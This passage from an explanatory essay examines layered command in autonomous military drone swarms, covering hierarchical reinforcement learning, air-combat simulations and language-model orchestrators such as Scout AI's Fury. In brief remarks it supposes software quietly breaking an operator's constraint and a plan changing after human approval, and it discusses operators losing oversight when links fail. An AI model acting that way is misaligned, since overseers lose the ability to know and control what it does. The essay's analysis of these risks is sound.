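In March 2026, Jia, Wu and colleagues published a similar design for drones in *Hierarchical Observe-Orient-Decide-Act Enabled UAV Swarms in Uncertain Environments*. It starts from the OODA loop of U.S. Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described decisions as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. The design has one such loop in each swarm, another at a regional level that combines data from several swarms, and a third at a global level.

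Jia and colleagues' main example is the choice of radio frequencies. Each swarm maps the signals around it and adjusts its transmissions at once if it detects a problem. The regional loop merges the swarms' maps and sends adjustments both down to the swarms and up to the global loop, which plans the use of frequencies across the whole area. Decisions near the top cover a larger area and take longer, as in 4D/RCS, and the lowest level reacts first. Jia and colleagues do not cite 4D/RCS, but slides from NIST also label levels of that architecture as OODA loops.

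The newer proposal drops much of the military structure. Its levels are a swarm, a region and the whole network, rather than the sections, platoons and battalions of 4D/RCS. It defines no command vocabularies and has no equivalent of the surrogate superiors. It adds network function virtualisation, which moves software functions between machines and links them as needed. A planning function would not be permanently tied to one computer, so a tier could continue on other hardware. But the two upper levels depend on communication, and Jia and colleagues list unreliable links and limited bandwidth among the unsolved problems.

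Jia and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation, averaging 10,000 runs in which fifteen drones searched for moving targets in a square 100 metres on a side. The three-level version found targets faster and more often than versions with one or two levels. The researchers attribute this partly to the wider view that the upper levels provide, while drones in the one-level version had only their own sensors. That makes it hard to tell whether the drones gained from layered decisions or just from shared information. A fairer test would give every version the same information and vary only where the decisions are made.

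In a second simulation, the quality of the network service improved and the rate of errors in setting up chains of software functions fell as the number of decision cycles rose from one to eight. The researchers call this number the "depth" of the loop, but it counts repetitions, so the result does not show that eight tiers would work better than one. They also leave open how to balance autonomy with human supervision, which the 2002 design addressed by giving every node an operator interface.

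### One reconnaissance order in the 76-aircraft force

Suppose a human orders the hypothetical drone force's mission controller to search 72 km of coast, up to 10 km inland, and report every vehicle. The controller's map is coarse but good enough to divide the coast into four 18 km stretches. The controller simulates a few ways to assign the carriers, picks the one with the best score and sends each carrier its stretch, a deadline and the acceptable risk.

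Each carrier divides its stretch among three groups, giving each 6 km. It also decides where to release them and allows 45 minutes for the search. A group has six aircraft, including its leader, so the leader assigns each one a strip 1 km wide and 10 km deep. If a camera covers a width of 250 metres, each aircraft has to fly the length of its strip four times. At 20 metres per second, one pass takes 500 seconds, which fits within the leader's 10-minute horizon. The whole search takes 33 minutes and 20 seconds, ignoring turns.

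The leader can assign each pass as ten 1 km legs, each taking 50 seconds. The aircraft's software divides a leg into 100-metre pieces of 5 seconds, then into 10-metre pieces, and finally into motor commands. The motor commands contain no information about vehicles or the coast. The purpose of the flight remains in the higher nodes and in the software that examines the camera's images.

Reports move up the tiers. If two neighbouring aircraft photograph the same truck, the group leader should detect the duplicate and report one truck to the carrier. The carrier combines the sightings from its three groups, and the mission controller gives the human a map of the whole coast. A mistake in matching the two photographs would be passed up with the report.

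Suppose that one aircraft crashes after 3 km. It leaves 37 km unflown, or 7.4 km for each of the other five, which adds just over 6 minutes. The group still finishes within its 45 minutes, so the leader can divide the strip again and report the loss to the carrier. If two aircraft crash at that point, the remaining four have to fly an extra 18.5 km each and would finish almost 4 minutes late. The leader can't solve that alone, so the carrier has to extend the deadline or move some of the work to another group. If it can do neither, the problem goes to the mission controller.

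The human might see only a note about the first crash in a report. Handling the crash locally keeps the search going and spares the human a decision about one small drone. It also means that the group leader, not a person, decided that the loss was acceptable and the others should continue. If the drone was shot down, that decision could lead to the loss of the rest of the group.

### Shared tasks and shared resources

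The search divides easily because each aircraft can examine its strip without information about the next one. Following a truck is harder to divide because the truck moves from one area to another. Driving along the coast at 15 metres per second, it crosses a group's 6 km in under 7 minutes. It may also enter another carrier's area. The only node above both carriers is the mission controller, whose next scheduled plan may be more than two hours away.

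4D/RCS has some ways around this. An unexpected event can interrupt the schedule and start a new plan, and nodes can exchange information directly with others at their own level. Vehicles may also answer a neighbour's request for help without an order from above. But a superior can still give formal commands only to its own subordinates. The second group can learn that the truck is coming, but it has been told to search its strips, and someone has to decide whether following the truck matters more. Dividing the work by area suited the search but doesn't suit the pursuit, so the mission controller may have to divide it again by target.

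Some tasks need several aircraft to act at the same time. Two drones can locate a radio transmitter by measuring its direction from different places, but they must measure simultaneously if the transmitter is moving. Albus and colleagues handle such cases by making a step in one subordinate's plan wait for a condition in another's. Each such link lets one aircraft's delay also delay the other, and with enough links the separate jobs become a single job again. Albus, Barbera and Schlenoff (2004), in *Progress and Prospects for Collaborative Tactical Behaviors*, proposed that teams of ground and air vehicles share knowledge of both procedures and facts. That would help them coordinate, but it would require more communication and lose some of the simplicity that made the layers attractive.

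Groups can also compete for the same resource. Suppose a carrier can relay four video feeds, and each of its three groups has two sightings to show. Each group's best plan uses two feeds, so the three plans together need six. The carrier can allocate the feeds because it is above all three groups, but it has to compare their sightings. A leader's score for its own plan doesn't include what the other groups would lose. Albus and colleagues let schedulers negotiate over shared resources and let the designer decide how much to rely on negotiation.

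The conflict is harder to settle between carriers. Two carriers near a shared boundary might both detect the same quiet radio channel, switch to it and interfere with each other. If both then move to the same second channel, the problem repeats. The regional loop proposed by Jia and colleagues could assign them different channels, but it needs a working link to both, and the interference may have broken that link. Engineers could decide in advance that the lower-numbered carrier chooses first. This would stop the repeated switching without any communication, but the lower-numbered carrier would get the channel even when the other needed it more.

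## Controllers that learn to direct other controllers

In 4D/RCS, people wrote the list of tasks that each node could perform and the rules for dividing them. Reinforcement learning lets software find such rules by trial and error. A program observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to collect as much reward as possible. Later rewards count for less, because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

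Trial and error works badly when a task needs a long series of correct actions before any reward arrives. A drone that moves its control surfaces at random will almost never find a truck, so it has almost no successes to learn from. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the problem between two policies. The high-level policy picks a goal or a skill, such as searching a valley, and the low-level policy carries it out for a while before the high-level policy picks again. Each learns from its own reward, so a designer might reward the low-level policy for covering the valley and the high-level policy for finding the truck.

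### Orders that last several steps

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, represent a skill as an option, which has three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a stopping condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door, for example, can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open.

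The high-level policy has to learn what each option is worth. Suppose it starts option o in state s, and the option stops k steps later in state s′. It then updates its estimate of the option's value, Q(s, o):

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here r is the discounted reward collected during the k steps, max Q(s′, o′) is the value of the best option available afterwards, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

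For example, a drone spends three steps searching a valley, with a reward of −1 per step, and ends where the best next option is worth 10. With γ = 0.9, r is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and the next option contributes 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the search was worth 4.58. If the old estimate was 2 and α is 0.5, the new estimate is 3.29. If the drone had needed six steps to reach the same place, the search would have been worth only 0.63. The high-level policy can therefore learn that an option is slow without any information about how it works.

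Options can also make planning faster. Sutton and colleagues tested them on a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. When the software planned one cell at a time, each round of calculation extended accurate values by one cell. With options that led to the hallways, two rounds extended them to every room. But the hallway options alone could not reach a goal in the middle of a room, because none of them stopped there. Similarly, a drone force limited to a fixed set of orders cannot reach a goal if none of those orders ends there.

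The software can stop an option before it finishes. At each step, it can compare the value of continuing with the value of switching, and switch if switching has the higher value. This is more like a commander changing an order than a subordinate using initiative, because the comparison uses the high-level policy's estimates.

### Feudal learning and military obedience

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Dayan and Hinton proposed a way for lower levels to learn to follow orders. As in a feudal fief, each manager sets tasks for its sub-managers and decides how to reward or punish them, while having to satisfy a manager of its own. A command starts as an arbitrary signal and acquires meaning as the sub-manager learns which behaviour earns a reward when that signal is present.

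Under the reward hiding rule, a sub-manager is rewarded for achieving the goal its manager set, even if that goal is useless to the manager's own superior. If it misses the goal, it gets no reward, even if its actions happen to achieve the superior's goal. A second rule, information hiding, limits each level to the detail it needs. A sub-manager isn't told what task its manager received, and the manager is told only whether the sub-manager succeeded and what resources it used, not how it did the work.

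Dayan and Hinton tested the idea in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they divided repeatedly into quarters, with a manager for each area. A manager in the middle levels could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search of the current area. It learned from a move only if every level below had done as ordered, since otherwise it might learn the wrong lesson about an order that had not been carried out. The feudal system started more slowly than a single-level learner, because it wasted moves on impossible orders, but then overtook it. The pattern was similar after they moved the goal, since the lower managers could still cross the maze. Dayan and Hinton did little to tune the learning settings, so the size of the advantage is not very informative.

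Reward hiding lets sub-managers become good at carrying out orders while the managers above them are still learning which orders to give. Armies drill recruits for a similar reason, but mission command requires more than drill. In the earlier river example, a feudal sub-manager in the lieutenant's place would earn its full reward for taking the houses, even with the bridge gone, and nothing for finding a ford. It would not have been told that the battalion wanted to reach the far bank. It would also have no incentive to refuse an unlawful order, since carrying one out earns the same reward as carrying out any other.

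Dayan and Hinton recognised part of this drawback. A sub-manager that knew its manager's task could sometimes do better by bypassing the manager. But if every level knew everything, each would have to solve a problem as large as the whole. A statement of intent is a compromise that gives subordinates a little of the wider picture. An engineer could add a similar statement to a feudal system, though each level would then have more to learn.

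### When every level succeeds and the plan is still poor

Even when every order is sensible and every level obeys, the overall plan can be worse than it needs to be. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* distinguishes two standards for a plan. A plan is hierarchically optimal if no other plan that fits the hierarchy earns more reward. It is recursively optimal if each level does its own task as well as possible, given how the levels below it behave.

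In Dietterich's example, a robot has to get from the left room of a maze to a goal in the right room, with a penalty of 1 for each move. Two doors connect the rooms. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. Suppose the robot starts 4 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower one.

| Route | Moves to the door | Moves from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
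| Lower door | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Upper door | 4 | 2 | 6 |

If the first task is just to leave the room, the low-level policy takes the lower door. The policy for the right room then follows the shortest path from there. Both policies do their tasks perfectly, but the robot makes 8 moves instead of 6.

The programmer can fix this by adding a final reward of −2 for leaving by the upper door and −6 for leaving by the lower. The upper route now scores −6 and the lower one −8, so the low-level policy picks the upper door. The added rewards partly substitute for commander's intent, because they reflect what the robot has to do after it leaves the room. However, the programmer has to know the right numbers in advance. Alternatively, software can start with guesses, solve the problem, correct the guesses and repeat. This process eventually finds the best plan the hierarchy allows, but it may take as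 long as solving the problem without a hierarchy.

Designers often settle for recursive optimality because it makes skills reusable. A policy that leaves the room by the nearest door works for any goal, while one tuned to a particular goal may need retraining when the goal moves. A drone force that receives a different mission every day would need reusable skills, even though using them would waste some effort.

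A badly defined task can cause worse trouble. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the task for the right room counts leaving the room as success. From most positions, the nearest way to succeed is to go back through a door. The robot then goes back and forth between the rooms forever, completing a task each time it changes rooms.

### Two air-combat simulations

Two studies from 2025 applied hierarchical learning to combat aircraft. They came from overlapping teams at IDSIA, a Swiss AI research institute, and Armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr et al., 2025) appeared in May. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio et al., 2025) followed in October with a more realistic simulator. Both papers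 call the high-level policy a commander.

| | May 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Two dimensions, constant altitude | Three dimensions, detailed flight physics |
| Aircraft | Two types based on the Rafale | F-16 and A-4 |
| Weapons | Cannon, plus rockets on one type | Cannon only |
| Commander's choices for each aircraft | Escape, or attack one of the two nearest opponents | Attack, engage or defend |
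| Battles used to train the commander | 3 against 3 | 3 against 3 |
| Battles tested | 2 against 2 up to 15 against 15 | 3, 5 and 10 a side |
| Result at 3 against 3 | 63.7% won, 16.2% lost, 20.1% drawn | 90% won, 7% lost, 3% drawn |

Both teams first trained the low-level policies against increasingly difficult opponents. The May team started with stationary targets and ended with earlier versions of the policies themselves. Both teams then froze the low-level policies and trained the commander to choose among them. For this, the May team used Proximal Policy Optimization, a common method that limits how much one update can change a policy. The October team adapted a newer method, which did only slightly better than the older one (90% versus 88% at 3 a side).

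The October commander won 87% of its battles at 5 a side and 83% at 10 a side, although it had trained only at 3 a side. The May commander won more than half its battles up to 5 a side, but most battles at 10 and 15 a side ended in draws. When opponents outnumbered its aircraft by 4 to 2 or 5 to 3, it won, lost and drew about equally often.

The commander's own contribution is harder to judge. Both teams compared their system with a single-level learner. The May learner did worse than the commander, and the October learner won no battles and lost 94–98% of them. But neither had the staged training, and the October learner also had to learn to fly and fight without the pre-trained behaviours. A fairer test would keep the same behaviours and remove only the commander.

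In the October tests, the opponents chose among trained behaviours at random, with a 70% chance of attacking, 20% of engaging and 10% of defending. At 3 a side, the commander's choices averaged 76%, 20% and 4%. Because the two mixes were so similar, the commander's advantage probably came mostly from picking the right behaviour at the right moment. However, an opponent that chooses at random is easy to beat. In May, the opponents normally fled about a quarter of the time. When they always fought, the commander's win rate fell to about 50% and it lost more often.

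### What the "commander" decides

The October commander selects one of three trained behaviours for each aircraft: attack, which tries to destroy the enemy; engage, which tries to get into position behind it; and defend, which keeps away from it. The low-level policy operates the control surfaces and throttle and decides when to fire.

An order to the low-level policy lasts for at most 15 of that policy's actions. The simulator advances 0.01 seconds per step, so if the low-level policy acts at every step, an order lasts at most 0.15 seconds, which is too short for a person to give or approve each one.

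The software applies a commander policy to each aircraft separately, so no single commander directs the team. All the F-16s use one trained policy and all the A-4s use another. The policy receives data about its own aircraft, the two closest opponents and the nearest friendly aircraft. In a real force, each aircraft could carry its own copy, and no order would have to pass between them. This "commander" is closer to a pilot's tactical judgment than to an officer in charge of a formation. It issues tasks but receives none, since the reward fixed its goal during training. To work as a middle tier, it would also need a way to accept different goals.

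In May, Selmonaj and colleagues tried a single commander that received the combined data from every aircraft and chose for all of them. The best version won 60.6% of its battles, slightly fewer than the separate copies, and it could handle only the number of aircraft it had trained with. The separate copies' win rate fell from 63.7% to 48.2% when each could consider three nearby opponents instead of two. A perfect learner could have ignored the third opponent, so the drop probably reflects the difficulty of learning with more choices. Too little choice also lowered the win rate, to 53.5% for a commander that could order an aircraft to fight or flee but not select its target.

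The May aircraft did not always behave as their orders implied. Some fled when ordered to fight, even when they greatly outnumbered their opponents, which the researchers attributed to too little training in lopsided battles. The fight order activated a policy trained with penalties for being shot down as well as rewards for kills, so it could also lead an aircraft to flee. Aircraft ordered to escape could still shoot.

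The rewards also determined what the software could ignore. The researchers tried penalizing aircraft for being hit by friendly fire as well as for firing it. This reduced such incidents but produced more draws, so they left out the extra penalty. The commander's reward included no penalty for friendly fire. That is harmless in a simulation, but an armed force would have to include everything it cares about in the rewards or enforce it some other way.

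### Adding more tiers

The hypothetical force of 76 aircraft would need at least three layers of software that have learned to assign tasks to the layer below: the mission controller, the carriers and the group leaders.

*DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts two learned tiers above a fixed autopilot. The upper tier gives each aircraft a role, such as leader or supporter, and holds it for a set interval so that roles don't switch too often. The lower tier picks one of 12 commands, which include turning, climbing and launching a missile, and the autopilot flies the manoeuvre. The system won 87% of its simulated battles. A role only changes how an aircraft chooses its own actions, so the leader does not command the supporter. The formula for assigning roles includes an average over the whole team, so real aircraft would have to share data to calculate it, although Liu and colleagues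 say that each aircraft acts on local observations alone.

*Smart Commander* (Si, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is organised more like a military staff, although its subject is maintenance and logistics. A "General Commander" selects missions for a simulated fleet of 12 aircraft, and three commanders below it assign aircraft, repair bays and spare parts. The fleet completed 92.1% of its missions, compared with 87.3% for a single-level learner and 81.6% for fixed rules, though the rules cost slightly less overall. Unlike a feudal manager, the General Commander receives a weighted sum of its subordinates' rewards, so its own reward depends directly on how well they do their jobs. This system also has only two tiers.

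Extra tiers are hard to train because each one learns from the behaviour of the others. If the "attack" policy changes, what the commander has learned about the results of ordering an attack goes out of date. The Swiss teams avoided this by freezing the lower level before training the commander. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026), a design for search and rescue, lists simultaneous learning among the main weaknesses of earlier hierarchical systems. It also notes that those systems have no way to limit how far a change in one drone spreads through the swarm.

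In *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms*, Bychkov (2026) looks for such limits mathematically. In the model, individual drones adapt every 10–100 milliseconds, the group's coordination policy every 1–10 seconds, and a strategic level every 10–100 seconds. The drones can therefore change between 10 and 1,000 times for each update of the coordination policy. If each change shifts a drone's settings by at most Δ, n changes can shift them by up to nΔ, so Δ must be small enough for the coordination policy to keep up. Bychkov proves that the total error stays bounded if this and several other conditions hold, and shows with numerical examples that violating just one can let the error grow without limit. The strategic level adjusts how the lower levels learn but does not assign them tasks, so the three levels of learning are not three tiers of command.

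### From simulation to real aircraft

Both Swiss teams tested their controllers only in simulation. The May simulator modelled only speed and direction, and neither distance nor faulty sensors hid anything from the aircraft. The October simulator had much better flight physics, but its weapons were still unrealistic. It had no missiles, and an aircraft in a zone up to 3.5 km in front of an enemy's cannon had an 80% chance of being destroyed at every step, or 96% after two steps, making the cannon far deadlier than any real one. The researchers had begun to connect their system to VR-Forces, a widely used defence simulator, but all the reported results came from their own environment.

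The hierarchy could make the move to real aircraft easier because engineers could test the "defend" policy on its own and, if it failed, replace it without changing the rest. But Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that fixed low-level policies may adapt poorly to new situations, and a real enemy can use tactics that never appeared in training.

The commander would probably need retraining too, because it learned from what each behaviour achieved in the simulator and how long it took. In the earlier valley example, a search was worth 4.58 if it took three steps but only 0.63 if it took six. If a real drone took twice as long as the simulated one, the commander would keep ordering searches as if they were worth 4.58 until it had enough experience with real drones to correct the estimate.

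## Language models that turn a spoken order into orders for machines

A 4D/RCS node accepts only the tasks on its list, and the commanders in the Swiss air-combat simulations chose among three orders. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can accept an order given in ordinary words, even if no programmer anticipated that order. It can also write orders for another language model, which can split them up further. An orchestrator puts such a model in command of a mixed fleet.

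### Scout AI's demonstration

The clearest public example is from Scout AI, a Californian company that Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded in 2024. In February 2026 it showed its orchestrator, Fury, directing a self-driving ground vehicle and armed drones in a closed military test in central California. The ground vehicle drove to a set point and released the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck.

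TechSpot, drawing on an interview Adcock gave to WIRED, reports that a person entered one command and a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) planned the mission. That model gave parts of the mission to models of about 10 billion parameters on the ground vehicle and the drones. Those smaller models then issued their own commands to the systems that drive the vehicle and fly the drones.

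At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the large model needs about 200 gigabytes of memory and a small one about 20. A small drone might carry a computer with 20 gigabytes of memory, but could hardly carry one with 200. The large model presumably ran elsewhere, so a drone that lost its link would have had only its own smaller model to rely on.

This is a shallow case of recursive delegation. An order needs two handoffs to reach a drone and a third inside it, while in the hypothetical force of 76 aircraft it needs up to four just to reach a drone. It is unclear whether the ground vehicle commanded the drones it carried. TechSpot's wording suggests that the vehicle directed them towards the truck, but in its own announcement, Scout AI (2026) describes an orchestrator that tasks every machine directly, which would mean the vehicle only transported the drones.

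The human apparently chose the target, since TechEBlog's *Scout AI Fury Agentic Battlefield* describes a commander giving Fury a goal, such as sending a vehicle to a location and launching drones at a specific target. Fury worked out the steps, assigned them and set their timing, and the smaller models decided how to drive and fly. When one drone identified the truck, Fury redirected the other machines and arranged what came next. The decision to detonate is the hardest to attribute, because TechSpot reports that a drone received "computational clearance" to do so but does not report which program gave the clearance or what that program checked.

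The two accounts also differ on what the human did after giving the order. According to Scout AI, Fury submitted its plan to the commander for approval and remained under human supervision. According to TechSpot, the system carried out the attack without human intervention in real time. Both can be true if the commander approved the plan and then only watched. But Fury adjusted the tasks after a drone found the truck. Unless the approved plan already provided for those changes, the commander had approved an earlier version of it.

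The demonstration shows that such a chain can work from the initial order through to an explosion. The published accounts mention no jamming, decoys or similar trucks nearby that Fury had to rule out, and Scout AI expected the system to need at least another year before it was ready to deploy. By April the company was training Fury for logistics first and autonomous weapons later, according to the news site OODA Loop.

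### The Pentagon's contest

Scout AI has competitors, including L3Harris with its swarm controller AMORPHOUS, and the Pentagon is paying companies to develop more. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a $100 million contest on 13 January. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, runs the contest with Donovan's group and the Navy. The software must accept orders by voice, text or touch. Companies had until 25 January to apply and must complete each round of development to reach the next. None can join after the first round starts. The Pentagon expects to make several awards, and successful companies can go straight on to further contracts.

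Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* describes a six-month contest in five phases. The first involves only software, and real vehicles come later. Later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* takes "launch to termination" to include attacking targets.

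The names of the bidders come from Bloomberg's reporting, which relies largely on anonymous sources.

| Bidder | Outcome | Reported role of its AI |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and xAI | Selected | The whole project |
| Applied Intuition and one other company, each with OpenAI as a partner | Selected | OpenAI's part is limited to turning commands into digital instructions |
| Palantir | Selected | Not reported |
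| Google | Selected, then withdrew on 11 February | Not reported |
| Anthropic | Not selected | Turning a commander's intent into instructions and coordinating the fleet |

Google told the government that it lacked the resources to continue in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. Internal records show that it decided to withdraw after an ethics review, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints Bloomberg's article.

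Six months from the application deadline would have been late July. According to Newsroom America, the Pentagon still had no results to report in its 19 November announcement and promised to publish them when the contest is complete. The Pentagon said the evaluation covers, among other things, whether operators can understand the vehicles as well as task them, but Newsroom America's account contains no scores and names no companies.

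Such announcements can overstate what the software decides. On 14 January the Pentagon released a video of a related experiment, Swarm Forge, in which one drone led three others in a nearly simultaneous attack on three simulated tanks. The narrator said that the lead drone would identify what to hit. But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told the news site Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

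### From a sentence to a plan

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes sample orders from the contest's guidance for companies. One is to place five craft "in echelon left", a slanting formation unrelated to echelons of command. It leaves the software little to decide except speed and spacing. Another is for the craft to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", which requires the software to decide what counts as a threat.

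AI Spectrum India gives a longer example of a possible request: scan a coastline, give priority to fast-moving craft, keep radio silence, avoid a certain zone and report back within minutes. Suppose a human gives this order to the mission controller of the 76-aircraft force and wants the first report in ten minutes. The table shows how the order passes through the software and which choices a lieutenant or sergeant would otherwise have made.

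| Step | What the software does with the coast order | A junior commander's choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Turns speech into text, then into separate entries for the task, area, priorities and limits | No, if the words are clear |
| Fill in | Decides what speed counts as fast and where the coastline ends | Yes |
| Check | Compares the plan with the zone, the deadline and the radio silence | Yes, when the limits conflict |
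| Assign | Decides which carriers and groups search which stretch | Yes |
| Confirm | Shows the human a plan and waits for approval | The superior approves, but the junior commander chooses what to explain |
| Monitor | Compares reports with the plan and decides which ones the human should see | Yes |
| Revise | Sends a group after a fast boat and leaves a gap in the search | Yes, within the commander's intent |

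Software can get the words of an order wrong before any judgment is involved. According to Breaking Defense, voice control is probably the hardest part of the contest, because the software has to work in the noise of a battle. If it mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty", it will draw the forbidden zone in the wrong place.

The model uses most of its discretion to fill in what the order leaves out. If the order mentions fast boats without giving a speed, the model has to choose one. With a limit of 10 knots, the drones may spend their time on fishing boats, and with a limit of 30 they may ignore a patrol boat. A lieutenant who had worked on that coast for a month would know which boats mattered, but the model has only its training and whatever information the force has given it.

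Ordinary software can do much of the checking better than a language model can. For example, a short program can calculate exactly whether a flight path enters a zone. But the program uses the coordinates that the language model entered, so if one is wrong, it could approve a path through the real zone. Scout AI says that Fury enforces limits on timing, priorities, mission phases and the authority to act, and Otis says it is designed to follow set rules of engagement. It is unclear from these statements whether a separate program enforces these limits or Fury relies on the language model to follow them.

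The coast order also contains a conflict. Drones that keep radio silence can't report within ten minutes unless they fly home. Perhaps the human meant silence until the first sighting, or silence for the drones but not for the carriers. A lieutenant would notice the conflict and ask what the human meant. Software would find no acceptable plan if it treated both limits as absolute, and might break one without telling the human if it treated them as preferences.

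Fury assigns the work by using each vehicle's documentation to write instructions in the format that vehicle accepts. Engineers therefore don't have to rewrite a vehicle's software before adding the vehicle to the fleet, or draw up a command vocabulary for every level as they did for 4D/RCS. A fixed vocabulary does prevent some mistakes, however, such as confusing units. If one drone measures altitude in feet and another in metres, both will accept the number 300, but the first will fly at about 91 metres and the second at 300.

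Fury can also task machines in ordinary language, so the model on each vehicle has to interpret the order again, and errors can grow from one interpretation to the next. Flaherty explains in *Swarm control* that Fury uses vision-language-action models, which turn video of the surroundings and a written instruction into instructions for the robot. Engineers make them by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it further on video, robot data and matching instructions. If the order concerns a red vehicle, the drone's model might have to decide whether the car in its camera is the right one, or even whether it is red.

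### What the human approves

Approving a plan gives the human the same check that Sherman's reply gave Grant, but only if the plan lists the choices that the software made for itself. Two lines could record that the software had set "fast" at 30 knots and had decided to break radio silence after a sighting. The human could read them faster than a map of the coast with 76 coloured tracks, which would show neither choice.

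The list can't cover what happens after approval, because Fury adjusts its plan as the situation changes. In the planning example based on 4D/RCS, a person had 2.4 hours between the mission controller's scheduled plans, but an orchestrator that revises its plan at every sighting could produce several in a minute. A designer could have the software ask for fresh approval only for important changes, such as a new target or area. The software would then have to recognise those changes, and it could get that wrong too.

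Approval and supervision also depend on the link. The contest's guidance assumes that enemy jamming or terrain will sometimes cut it, and that the orchestrator may eventually have to run with no connection to distant computers. It therefore requires a display that accurately shows which machines the operator can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". If a carrier lost contact four minutes ago and the screen still shows its last position, the operator may believe the group is waiting for permission to continue when it has already gone ahead. In the coast search, deliberate radio silence would create the same situation.

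### Where translation ends

Several bidders and officials have tried to separate interpreting an order from acting on it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not be used to operate the swarm, integrate weapons or authorise targets. Defence officials who spoke to Manson also wanted to limit generative AI to translation and keep it from controlling how drones behave.

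The distinction between translating and planning is clear for an order like "left", because the instruction to the drone contains nothing that the person didn't say. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* gives the example of "find the red vehicle", which doesn't specify how to look, where to start or how many drones to send. A language model that outputs only a search task and a description of the vehicle, leaving other software to plan the search, is translating, whereas one that outputs routes is planning. OpenAI's limit is therefore meaningful only if the format that connects its model to the rest of the system carries no more detail than the human gave. According to AI Spectrum India, bidders have to convert speech into a universal command format and then select actions from a "playbook" for each type of vehicle, which could keep translation separate from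 planning.

Even a narrow format leaves room for interpretation, as the order about Line Bravo shows. Suppose the format needs a list of the objects that count as threats. A translator that enters "vehicles" instead of "armed vehicles" gives the drones broader permission and can change which objects they act against, even though it has not chosen a target or fired anything.

Anthropic proposed a larger role for its models than OpenAI did. Its bid included coordinating the fleet as well as translating orders, but no autonomous targeting or weapons decisions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. The company opposes the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. One person familiar with the bid said the company considered the project acceptable partly because a human could still monitor the system and stop it. A human can do so only while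 the communications link works, and the contest requires software that keeps functioning without a link.

### Plain language or menus

Donovan argues for plain language because commanders already use it to express the effects they want, along with constraints, timing and priorities, while menus make them do work the machine should do. Speech also suits soldiers in combat, who want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. An orchestrator that any soldier could use would reduce the need for trained operators. Donovan accepts, however, that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

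One argument for using language models to turn spoken orders into machine orders is that it fits mission command, in which a commander states a purpose and leaves the method open. That is almost impossible to do with a menu of waypoints and altitudes.

The objection is that a menu makes its user decide things that a spoken order lets them skip. An empty box for minimum speed reminds the user that "fast" needs a number. When the order is spoken, the software will supply a number whether or not the human has thought about it. Officers can leave things unsaid because they have trained together and know how the others think. Otis likens Scout AI's work to training soldiers, who arrive with general intelligence and then learn the job. But a captain learns from experience which lieutenant tends to misunderstand orders, and would have to learn the same about the software, which may behave differently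 after the next update.

Menus have hidden choices too, since most people never change the default settings. An orchestrator could combine the two methods by letting the human speak and then showing the order as a completed form, with its own guesses marked. That would answer most of the objection for an operation planned an hour ahead, but it would help much less when the human has only ten seconds.

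The software could also ask. It should do so if the chance p that its guess is wrong, multiplied by the loss L from a wrong guess, exceeds the cost c of asking:

p × L > c

If a question delays the search by 30 seconds and a wrong guess wastes the whole search, which took 2,000 seconds in the earlier example, the software should ask whenever p, the chance that its guess is wrong, is above 1.5%. But an order can leave many details open. If the software guesses ten details, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, it will ask about none of them and still get at least one wrong about 10% of the time. It would do better to add up these chances and ask one question about the whole order.

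When the order is to use a weapon, L includes the lives of people the drone might kill by mistake, so the software should ask a question even when p is very small. The rule works only if the software estimates p accurately. Manson points out that language models sometimes present false statements as reliable. If a model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, it will set p near zero and won't ask.

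### Measuring an orchestrator's errors

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the United States has to try AI of this kind to stay competitive. Horowitz also thinks it is difficult to verify that the models behave reliably and securely. Neither Scout AI's announcement nor the Pentagon's gives a success rate, and one successful demonstration provides very little information about it. If a system's true success rate were only 5%, it would still succeed in one test out of 20. More generally, n successes in n independent tests rule out, with 95% confidence, any success rate below

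0.05^(1/n)

One success therefore rules out only success rates below 5%. It would take 59 successes in a row to support a rate of 95%, and 299 to support 99%. If each test destroys a drone and a truck, that many tests would be expensive, so most would have to be simulated. Simulations could test fairly well how the model interprets orders, because the words are the same in a simulator, but they would test the effects of cameras, radios and weather less well.

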